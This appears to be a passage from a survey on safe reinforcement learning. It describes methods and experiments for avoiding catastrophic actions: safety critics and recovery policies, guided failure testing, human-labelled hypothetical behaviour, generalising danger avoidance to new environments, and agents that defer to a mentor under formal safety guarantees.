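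Later research has returned to studying dead ends in agents that explore, and to using medical records to search for good treatments. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, construct a boundary between safe and unsafe states, aiming to avoid dead ends without making the agent too cautious to explore. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) uses records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to learn doses of painkillers and sedatives.

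### Staging accidents under supervision

Engineers who stage accidents can choose which ones the agent learns from. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) started an agent at various points in simulated mazes and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a robot arm had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. The researchers guided the gripper close to the red block, then added random noise to its movements so that it was likely to knock something over.

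A network called a *safety critic* learns from these examples to estimate the risk of each action:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, E is the average over what may happen next, and γ_risk is a discount factor. The next action a′ comes from the agent's current policy, whereas Q_D assumes the best possible action. A clumsy robot beside a staircase could be safe according to Q_D, because it is able to turn round, but at high risk according to the safety critic, because it probably won't turn round.

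With γ_risk = 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in ten steps has a value of 0.35, and one that is certain to happen in twenty has a value of 0.12. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore give about eleven steps' warning of such a collision.

The agent has two policies. A *task policy* pursues only the reward. If the estimated risk of its proposed action exceeds the threshold, a *recovery policy*, trained only to reduce that risk, acts instead. This resembles a blocker, except that it replaces the action with a learned manoeuvre that can last several steps.

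When the recovery policy takes over, the software records the action that the task policy *proposed*, together with what happened next. If the delivery robot's task policy proposes "forward" at the stairs and the recovery policy turns the robot round, the task policy learns that "forward" leads back to the corridor and has no reason to keep proposing it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task. But the task policy could be dangerous if somebody later removed the recovery policy, because it has learned only that going forward at the stairs is useless and not that it leads to a fall.

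Thananjeyan and colleagues measured performance by dividing the number of successes by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was three times as high, though each method had only three runs. The ratio is a reasonable measure when violations are a nuisance but less suitable when they are catastrophes, because an agent with 100 successes and 9 violations scores about the same as one with 1,000 successes and 99 violations.

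The agent performed much worse on the block task when it was not first trained on the staged data. The standard dataset had 20,000 transitions, but 1,000 were enough for good results.

Continuing to update the safety critic and recovery policy during the task mattered less, so a designer could freeze the critic to avoid the risk of it forgetting the staged accidents as newer data dilute them. Freezing would also stop it from learning about dangers that nobody had staged, though a critic that keeps updating typically learns about those only after the agent has run into them.

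In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the agent could call a human supervisor at that point.

Newer methods for real robots focus more on recovering from near-failures. In *SEVI* (2026), people operate the robot remotely to demonstrate these recoveries. The recovery policy learns from the demonstrations only how to return to a safer region, where the task policy can resume. It also stays close to the operators' actions, which reduces the risk of untested manoeuvres but may not help in situations that no operator has demonstrated. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a learned world model to predict the safety cost over the next several steps, and hands control to a recovery policy if that cost is too high.

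### Using the failures of weaker agents

A well-trained agent may fail so rarely that its designers have no failures to learn from. Random tests are then a poor way to check whether it is safe. A tester needs about 3N episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in N episodes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company for which a single accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Random testing would take at least 100 million miles to confirm that the car is safe enough.

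After 300,000 training episodes, one of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Even with 300,000 random tests, the testers would have had a 6.5% chance of seeing no failures.

The method instead learns from failures during training, when the agent was weaker. A network receives the starting conditions of an episode (the shape of a racetrack, or the humanoid's initial posture) and the stage of training, and predicts the probability of failure. To test the finished agent, the software draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

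The predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank the situations correctly. Suppose the delivery robot fell on 10% of trips over wet floors and 1% of trips over dry ones early in training, and the finished robot is 10,000 times safer on both. A predictor that greatly overestimates the finished robot's risk will still direct the tests to wet floors.

The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, over five agents in each environment. The second method starts new episodes from the conditions that led to failures in training.

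| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying old failures | No failures found | 10,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

To find a failure in a typical agent, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as testing guided by the predictor in the driving task, and 3,100 times as many in the humanoid task. There, the predictor cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, though training it took another 70 minutes.

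Replaying old failures can give false reassurance. In the driving task, fewer than 20 of the old failures involved tracks that could appear in the test, and the finished agents handled all of them. One of the humanoid agents also passed every old test, but these agents could still fail in other situations.

The predictor can also help estimate how often an agent fails. The software tests risky situations more often than they would occur naturally, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this. If it runs a situation 100 times as often, each failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. The correction removes the distortion that oversampling causes in fear models and replay buffers. To get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% confidence, this method needed 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000.

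Designers can use these results to choose a safer agent or to train the agent further on the situations where it failed, but the results do not change its behaviour directly. In one test, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 versions had not failed once, so the testers had no basis for choosing between them. Using the predictor, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

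The method assumes that strong agents fail in the same kinds of situation as weak ones. If training has removed all the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the predictor will direct the tests to the wrong situations. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside it, which at most doubles the amount of testing, but random tests may also miss a rare new failure. Both methods draw starting conditions from the distribution the testers specify, so an excellent result in one building doesn't show how often the robot would fall in another.

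### Labelling accidents that never happened

An agent can also learn from hypothetical accidents. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST. First, the software learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. Next, it uses the model to generate hypothetical behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several networks learn to predict these labels. Finally, the agent uses the environment model to plan actions with high predicted rewards.

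The software looks for four kinds of behaviour to show the person:

- behaviour on which the networks disagree;
- behaviour with a high predicted reward, in case the prediction is wrong;
- behaviour with a low predicted reward, to collect more examples of danger;
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far.

For a hypothetical sequence of steps τ, it maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where J measures one of these four qualities and p is the probability of the sequence according to the environment model. A large λ keeps the examples realistic, while a small one allows stranger and possibly more informative examples.

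In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training, but near the trap during testing. Two methods that could get feedback only on places the agent had visited never learned about the trap, and their agents ended up in it 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without its agent visiting any, and the agent never entered the trap.

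This test favoured ReQueST, though. A program with perfect knowledge replaced the human. The researchers also coded the laws of motion by hand and set λ to zero, so the software could query any point on the map. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. In a car-racing game with a learned environment model, the method worked best when every hypothetical was realistic.

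*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. An agent had to collect up to three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty people spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and a network learned from their recordings to predict future images. People then spent ten hours watching short clips of imagined behaviour. For each clip, they drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was, with negative values near the edge.

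An ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by the people who explored the arena. The trained ReQueST agent fell very rarely, but it collected two apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

Rahtz and colleagues also retrained the system, including its environment model, without any recordings that contained a fall. The new agent was about as safe as the original. It could learn to turn back because people had marked the area *near* the edge as bad.

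Like intrinsic fear, this works only if there is some warning before a catastrophe. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation can go from safe to disastrous almost instantly. They suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that the model generalises. People must also be able to explore safely and recognise danger.

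The 3D arenas varied in colour and layout, but the agents didn't face a new kind of danger after training. A model trained on recordings of offices without lift shafts is unlikely to generate one, so nobody would get to label it as unsafe. The model can also simulate a known danger incorrectly. If it predicts that a car will jump over a forbidden region, as one world model did in the tests of shields, people may label the simulated drive as safe.

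## Does an agent recognise a known danger in an unfamiliar environment?

An agent can retain everything it learned about a danger and still fail to avoid it in a new environment. Researchers usually test for this by training an agent, freezing its weights and then changing its environment, so that forgetting can't explain a failure.

### A bridge that moves by one cell

In the lava world of Leike and colleagues, the bridge over the lava moves by only one cell between training and test. The change is visible in the agent's input, a matrix of numbers that gives the content of every cell. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

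Leike's team tested two algorithms, Rainbow (a refinement of DQN) and A2C (a close relative of A3C). After a million training steps, Rainbow's average return in the test was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava. Others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which loses 100 points. Because the averages combine the two failures, we can't tell from them how often the agents entered the lava.

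An agent trained on a single map can choose the best move from its own position alone, without looking at the lava. Its network can therefore learn a perfect policy for that map without learning that lava is dangerous wherever it appears. Leike and colleagues deliberately used one training map, because if the agent had trained on many versions of the lava lake, the test map would have been just another version.

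"AI Safety Gridworlds" suggests two ways to solve the lava task. The agent can check where the lava is at every step and steer round it, or it can take the path that stays furthest from the lava in the training map. The delivery robot could likewise watch for the edge of the stairs or keep to the far side of the corridor. Keeping its distance protects the robot even if its camera misses a change, provided the danger has moved by less than that distance.

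### From one map to a thousand

The obvious remedy is to train on more maps. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, by Kenton, Filos and colleagues, measured how much this helps in its 5-by-5 lava grids. The agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for entering the lava. They trained on up to 1,000 maps, then had one attempt at each new map, with no further learning.

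An ordinary DQN agent could perform perfectly on its training maps and still step into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 maps. When it failed to reach the goal, it often entered the lava instead of harmlessly running out of time.

In a harder version, the agent saw only the 3-by-3 area around it and uncovered the rest of the map as it moved. It solved fewer maps, but its catastrophe rate was similar. Lava next to the agent is visible in both versions, so a lack of information probably didn't cause the catastrophes.

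Kenton and colleagues then tried several modifications, of which two matter most here.

The first was an *ensemble* of nine DQNs. Each network started from different random weights and trained separately, and the agent chose the action with the highest average Q-value. Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. If each network chose wrongly in 10% of states, and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong in only about 0.09% of states. Networks trained on the same maps share many mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller.

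The second was a blocker, trained on every state and action from the agent's training to predict whether a catastrophe would follow. If the blocker rejected the agent's top-ranked action on a new map, the agent proposed its next-best one, and so on. If the blocker rejected every action, the episode ended.

In one test state, moving left led into the lava. One of the nine networks acting alone would have moved left, but the average of all nine favoured a different action, and the blocker also rejected the move left.

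Both modifications reduced catastrophes significantly, even when the agents had trained on very few maps. But with more than 100 training maps, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new maps than the ordinary DQN, which would be an acceptable trade if the danger were real. It may have solved fewer because the blocker also rejected too many harmless moves.

Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly in similar gridworlds after training on 10,000 maps. A designer would probably struggle to supply the equivalent for office buildings, which vary in many more ways than 25-cell grids do.

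### A jump that the agent can't take back

The same researchers repeated the test in CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts on the left and must reach a coin on the right. The researchers removed every hazard except lava. The agent gained 5 points for reaching the coin and lost 5 for falling into the lava or running out of time.

Five PPO agents were trained on each of four sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five agents, by majority vote or by averaging, didn't significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels, though it helped slightly with 10 training levels. Agents trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, did worse than the ordinary ones.

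Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference between the two games. In the grid, the agent is in the lava one step after the fatal move, so it is safe if it recognises lava beside it. In CoinRun, it lands in the lava a few steps after jumping and can't save itself in the air, so it must recognise beforehand that a jump will fall short. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of timing, because CoinRun also had more complicated images, a different learning algorithm and five networks instead of nine.

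The ensemble was more useful as an alarm. Each PPO agent has a value function, which estimates the reward still to come, and the researchers combined the five estimates into one score:

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the average of the five estimates and σ is their standard deviation, which is large when they disagree. Suppose four networks predict a return of 4 and the fifth predicts −4. The average is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 3.2. If all five predicted 2.4, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero. With α = −1 and β = 1, the first situation scores 0.8 and the second −2.4, so an alarm with a threshold of 0 would go off only in the first.

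When the agents had trained on only 10 levels, the disagreement term improved predictions of a fall one step ahead on 1,000 new levels. It helped less when predicting ten steps ahead or when the agents had trained on more levels. With or without the term, falls were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

The researchers proposed that the agent call a human when the score is high. But the alarm is most accurate one step before the agent touches the lava, when the agent is already in the air and a human can no longer help. An alarm early enough to prevent the jump is less accurate.

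### Planning for several possible cars

The agents in the lava grids had no way to be more careful on a new map than on a familiar one. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues designed a method, CARL, that adds this caution (*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, 2020). They compare it to an experienced driver in a rental car she hasn't driven before, who goes slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how the car handles.

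CARL first trains in simulators that differ in some hidden property, such as a car's width. Several networks learn to predict the next state and whether it will be catastrophic. Because the networks don't receive the car's width as an input, their predictions spread over the outcomes that different widths would produce.

In the new environment, a planner generates many possible action sequences, simulates each one with the networks and scores it:

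R(A) − λ · g(A)

R(A) is the average predicted reward of sequence A. For each step, the planner calculates the fraction of networks that assign a catastrophe a probability above a set threshold, and g(A) is the sum of these fractions. The constant λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a tight turn has a predicted reward of 10 and a wide turn a predicted reward of 6. Two of five networks predict that the car will hit the kerb at one point of the tight turn, so g is 0.4. With λ = 20, the tight turn scores 10 − 20 × 0.4 = 2. No network predicts a collision on the wide turn, so its score stays at 6 and the planner chooses it. A planner that considered only the average predicted reward would choose the tight turn.

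The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. The dynamics networks keep training on data from the new environment, so their predictions become more certain as the agent gains experience with the car. Zhang and colleagues found that adaptation was more stable when they kept the simulator data in the training set, which is also a form of replay.

They tested CARL on four tasks, each in conditions outside the training range:

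| Task | Training conditions | Hardest test | Result with CARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving round a corner | Car width 0.05 to 0.10 | Width 0.20 | The only method to complete the turn |
| Running with a disabled joint | Other joints disabled | Front foot disabled | Reward about 1,400, against nearly 1,200 for the next best; fewest catastrophes |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | Size 0.029 | Fewer drops than the same planner without caution |
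| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | Length 2.5 | A catastrophe in nearly every episode, but later than with other methods |

The driving test gives the clearest evidence that caution itself caused the difference in behaviour, because both planners used identical networks. The planner without caution clipped the corner. The cautious one drove more slowly, took a wider turn, and in some runs backed up before completing it.

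CARL was less successful in the pole task. At pole lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method had a catastrophe in every episode. The cautious planner also used much more of the rail to keep the pole upright, which brought it closer to running off the end. Within the training range, where caution isn't needed, the planner received slightly less reward in the driving and pole tasks.

Labels for catastrophic states were important. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without them, which judged each sequence by the worst half of its predicted rewards. This version earned a reward of only about 750 on the running task.

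CARL handled a car twice as wide as any in its training, so the simulators don't have to include the exact conditions of the new environment. But they probably have to vary the property that changes there. If every simulated road had the same grip, all the networks might confidently predict that the car will stay on the road in an icy bend, and g would stay at zero.

### Measuring the danger directly

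An agent has less need to recognise a danger if something else detects it. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* tests this idea in small gridworlds. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also learns from steps generated by a model of the environment. After the agent had trained on one map, the researchers put obstacles across its usual route. The agent observed only its own coordinates, so it could not see the obstacles and drove into one.

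An ordinary shield, which replaced each unsafe action with "stop", prevented the collision but left the agent stuck in front of the obstacle. The predictive shield checks whether the agent's route will remain safe for the next N steps. If not, it makes a temporary copy of the Q-values for nearby states, updates the copy by simulating what would happen with the shield switched on, and uses it to choose the next action. The agent got stuck in a loop with N = 0, but with N = 1 it reached the goal without retraining, on routes averaging 6% longer than the shortest safe ones.

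In a second test, a gate on the usual route stayed closed until the third time step. The unshielded agent ran into the gate. The agent with the predictive shield started on a detour, turned back when the gate opened, and arrived four steps earlier than an agent that had retrained on the new map.

To succeed, the shield needed an up-to-date model of which moves were unsafe and a safe fallback action, and the researchers supplied both. The experiment therefore tests how to respond to a danger that has already been located. Moving obstacles would make even this much harder. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of the largest grid in the experiment.

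A robot can get this information from its sensors. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, trained a four-legged robot whose lidar measures the distance to the nearest surface in 120 directions. A safety filter treats every measured point as an obstacle, whatever it belongs to. For a point x metres ahead of the robot and y metres to the side, the filter calculates

h = x² / 0.589² + y² / 0.394² − 1

and a negative h means that the point is too close. The filter repeats the calculation for 20 moments over the next four seconds, assuming that the robot starts to brake now. This adds up to 2,400 future checks. If the robot's intended command doesn't leave it enough room to stop, the filter changes the command by as little as possible.

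Like the puck with weak brakes, the robot can be moving too fast to stop in time, which is why the filter needs the future checks. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot in the filter's model travels another 25 centimetres while braking. A wall 70 centimetres ahead gives h = 0.41, which is acceptable. After braking, the wall would be 45 centimetres ahead and h would be −0.42. (The filter also requires a larger margin at the end of the manoeuvre, so it would intervene well before this point.)

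The robot trained on five maps with round pillars of a single size. Cinun and Hu then tested it in three new environments. The "low-shift" one had more pillars and swapped the start and goal. The "medium-shift" one had narrower passages, and the "high-shift" one had obstacles of other sizes, a square obstacle and even tighter gaps. The table shows the share of simulated runs that reached the goal. SEA-Nav is an earlier navigation method.

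| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Filter without future checks | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| SEA-Nav | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |

All of SAFTER's unsuccessful runs ended in a collision or a fall rather than a timeout, and the rate of these failures rose from 1.2% to 38.6% as the shift increased. SEA-Nav did nearly as well as SAFTER in the low-shift environment but failed every run in the high-shift one, which shows the risk of relying on a mild test. On a real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on one map and 23 of 30 on another, compared with 19 and 5 for the best alternatives.

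SAFTER's safety proof applies to a simplified model in which the filter acts continuously, whereas the actual filter recalculates ten times a second. The proof also doesn't cover surfaces hidden from the lidar or errors in how the legs carry out a command. Square obstacles reflect the lidar as well as round ones do, so the tight gaps in the high-shift environment probably contributed more to the failures there than the unfamiliar shapes did.

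Success also depends heavily on the policy behind the filter. During training, SAFTER calculates how the filter would alter each command and uses this to improve the policy. When Cinun and Hu replaced part of this calculation with an approximation that ignored the filter's corrections, success in the high-shift environment dropped from 61.4% to 6.2%, even though the filter worked as before.

Removing a small penalty that the robot received whenever the filter corrected it raised success in the high-shift environment to 76.2%. Success in the low-shift environment fell to 95.6%, but only because more runs timed out, and the rate of collisions and falls went down there too. Penalising an agent for relying on its filter can therefore make it less safe in unfamiliar environments.

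### Does robustness to one shift carry over to another?

The largest comparison so far is *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests 17 algorithms designed to withstand shifts and 6 standard ones under 273 altered conditions. In most tests, the agents trained on the normal task, and the researchers changed the conditions only after the agents had stopped learning.

The specialised algorithms did better on average, but their advantage was smaller under the most severe shifts. They led by 10.3 points on a normalised scale under the mildest shifts, such as gravity 10% stronger or weaker than normal, and by 5.1 points under the most severe, such as a 40% change in gravity, where both groups scored much lower.

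Robustness to one shift sometimes carried over to another. DR-SAC, which trains with randomly varied physics, did best when the physics changed and also when the robot's actions took effect late. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that distorts its observations, did best when either its observations or its actions were distorted. Some of its lead may come from longer training, since it had about 5 million steps and most competitors had 1 or 2 million. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shift an algorithm targets doesn't reliably predict which shift it will handle best.

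Combined shifts were much harder. The strongest algorithm that learns by interacting with its environment and the strongest that learns from a fixed dataset both fell below half of their normal scores when exposed to several shifts at once. Changed physics lowered scores the most, and the next most harmful shift depended on the task. A walking robot lost about two-thirds of its score when its actions were delayed, because it falls if it corrects its movement too late. A robot arm lost about a quarter of its score when the goal moved.

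Most of these scores measure reward, and an agent can keep its reward while becoming unsafe. In one test, a robot arm had to open a drawer under altered conditions while keeping the strain on its joints within a limit. DR-PPO, which also trains with varied physics, opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes but exceeded the limit in every episode. SPiDR-PPO, which is designed for safety, opened the drawer equally often and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

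The size of a visible change is a poor predictor of how much harm it will do. Chen and colleagues tested a robot controlled by a model that takes images and instructions as input. Blurring the camera image cut the robot's performance to a third of normal. Changing the brightness altered the image about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. A monitor that measured only how much the image had changed would therefore have flagged the brightness change instead of the blur.

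### Which dangers an agent is likely to recognise

How soon harm follows a decision seems to matter a great deal. An agent can learn to avoid lava in the next cell from fairly few examples, and a blocker can catch many of its remaining mistakes. If the harm comes several steps later, the agent must also predict the consequences of its action in the new environment. SAFTER makes this prediction with a model of braking, which stays accurate in front of an unfamiliar obstacle as long as the robot and the floor are the same.

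A danger is also easier to recognise if the agent can measure what makes it dangerous. The delivery robot may not recognise the dark glass staircase in a camera image, but a sensor that measures the drop in front of its wheels would give much the same reading there as at the concrete staircase.

An agent could instead rely on a model with broad visual knowledge, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gave driving agents a danger signal from such a model. In the hardest driving environment, the catastrophe rate fell by 12.2 percentage points across ten training runs. It did not detectably change in the medium environment, and it rose by 18.7 points in the easiest, though with only three runs. The environments differed in both traffic and map size, so the experiment can't show why the signal helped in only one of them.

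The last feature is how much the safe action depends on the agent's goal. The rule "stop before a drop" applies whatever the goal, but a safe route through a crowded warehouse depends on the destination. Agents find it harder to generalise safe behaviour when it depends on the goal. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) compared tasks that only required reaching a goal with tasks that also required avoiding obstacles, and found that most algorithms did poorly on unseen tasks with obstacles to avoid.

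Slutzky and Slor (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that better training may not be enough to close this gap. They trained networks to fly a simulated quadcopter by imitating either a safe teacher or an unsafe one. The networks imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they were considerably worse at imitating the safe one. Slutzky and Slor attribute this to how the right behaviour depends on the task, which they argue is more complicated when the task must be done safely than when it must only be done. If they are right, an agent that is good at new tasks may still need far more examples before it can do them safely.

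## When can asking for help guarantee safety?

A mentor who knows the building can show the delivery robot which of two identical doors is safe, so the robot can learn this without risking a fall down the lift shaft. But Theorem 4.1 shows that having a mentor isn't enough to guarantee safety. A guarantee also depends on how the agent decides when to ask and what it can infer from the answers.

Unlike the human overseer who trained the blocker in Pong, a mentor acts only when the agent asks. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also point out that a person may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous, even if they would never carry it out themselves. A mentor who chooses the actions therefore only has to behave normally to avoid such a sequence, whereas an overseer has to recognise it to stop it.

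### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that insists on trying everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They also designed an agent called *Mentee* that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee has beliefs about which computable environment it is in and what policy the mentor follows, and it updates both by Bayes' rule. On most steps, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs, and on the rest, the mentor acts.

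The probability that Mentee defers depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. If it gives a hypothesis probability w before watching and w′ afterwards, its *information gain* is

Σ w′ · log₂(w′ / w)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. Suppose the robot thinks the lift shaft is equally likely to be behind either door. If the mentor's choice settles the question, the robot gains 1 bit. It gains almost nothing from watching the mentor walk down a familiar corridor.

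Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep learning at the same rate forever. If its uncertainty is 20 bits, it can expect to gain half a bit of information at most 40 times. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor approaches zero, and that its expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, and that rewards far in the future count for little.

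They tested an approximate version in a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal explored until they fell into traps. Mentee avoided the traps and, averaged over 20 runs, earned more than its mentor while deferring on about 6.7% of steps.

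However, the design makes only Mentee's exploration safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises *expected* reward, so a mistaken belief about an unfamiliar corridor can still lead it into a trap.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter's *pessimistic agent* is more careful when it acts on its own. It takes its most probable models of the world, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

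Suppose the robot can go straight across a carpet or take a detour, β is 95%, and rewards range from 0 to 1.

| What the robot thinks may be true | Probability | Reward for going straight | Reward for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is sound | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The floor is slippery | 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The carpet covers a hole | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |

The three models together have a probability of 98%, so the robot ignores the remaining 2%. An agent that averaged over the models would go straight, for an expected reward of about 0.75. The pessimistic agent takes the detour because the worst-case reward for going straight is 0.

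To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every plan it has could end in zero reward.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Their proof uses a twin world that behaves exactly like the true world until the event happens, after which every reward is 0. Until then, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the twin never loses probability relative to the true world. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the worlds the agent considers. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst-case reward of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

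The probability that the agent never causes the event is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start. If w is one in a million, the agent needs a β of 99.999999% to be 99% safe. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, since this could greatly raise the probability of the true world, and with it the twin's.

The event only has to be simple enough for a program to detect within set limits on time and memory. The designers don't have to describe it or even know about it. The theorem can also cover a danger the agent has already met. If the robot has fallen once, "a second fall" is still an event that has never happened. But the theorem doesn't distinguish harmful events from useful ones, so a very pessimistic robot may also leave its first ride in a new lift to the mentor.

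Like Mentee, the pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and defers to it less and less. It can also do better than the mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability at every step, although heads earns twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

The agent has to keep track of every world that a large class of programs could generate, which takes too much computation to be possible in practice unless the class is very simple. The proofs also put no limit on how long the agent may take to match its mentor or to stop needing frequent help.

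### Learning from similar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference and prove how fast the risk shrinks. They assume that an agent can carry the mentor's advice over from one situation to a similar one, which they call *local generalization*. Let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

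| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

The left-hand side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do at the current input and copying what the mentor did at an earlier one. With L = 1, copying the mentor's action from an input 0.01 away adds at most 1 percentage point of risk.

Near a staircase, the assumption holds only if L is large. Ten centimetres before the edge, the mentor may still roll forward, but at the edge the same action is fatal. If the robot measures distance in metres, L has to be at least 10, and the bound on the robot's risk grows in proportion to L. A description of the scene that included the drop ahead would put the two positions further apart and allow a smaller L. The agent needs to measure how far apart two situations are, but it doesn't need to know L.

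The algorithm also needs a known class of policies that includes the mentor's. It works with a finite set of candidate policies that approximates the class, gives each one a weight, and does the following at every step:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor, follows the answer, and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action it proposes.
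3. It finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose *that same action*. If this input is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor and stores the new answer.
4. If the input is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

The robot compares its current input only with stored inputs where the mentor took the proposed action. Suppose the robot is at the top step and the candidate policy proposes "forward". The nearest stored input is 5 centimetres away, but the mentor turned back there. The nearest place where the mentor went forward is 3 metres away, so the robot asks for help. An ordinary novelty detector would classify the top step as familiar, so the robot would go forward without asking and fall.

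The agent needs both the weights and the distance check. The weights limit how many mistakes it makes, but a single mistake far from any advice could be fatal, so the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake is. The distance check alone isn't enough, because an agent that kept making slightly dangerous mistakes would eventually have a catastrophe. Using both limits the total risk to roughly the number of mistakes times the risk per mistake.

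This works only if the class of possible mentor policies is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The policies "stop if the edge is closer than c, otherwise go forward", one for each value of c, have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them goes forward at the nearer of two positions and stops at the further one. The class in the impossibility proof, where a coin toss decides the safe action in each of 10,000 sections, has a VC dimension of 10,000. With a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that inputs don't concentrate too heavily in a few places. It doesn't require this if the *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of simplicity, is finite.

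### How much help the guarantee requires

If n numbers describe each input and the agent runs for T steps, the bounds in Theorem 5.2 are, apart from constants and logarithms,

regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions ≈ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

Regret is again the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The table shows these rates for a million steps, with inputs at most about 1 apart.

| Numbers per input | Mistakes | Distance threshold | Regret | Questions |
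|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 720,000 |

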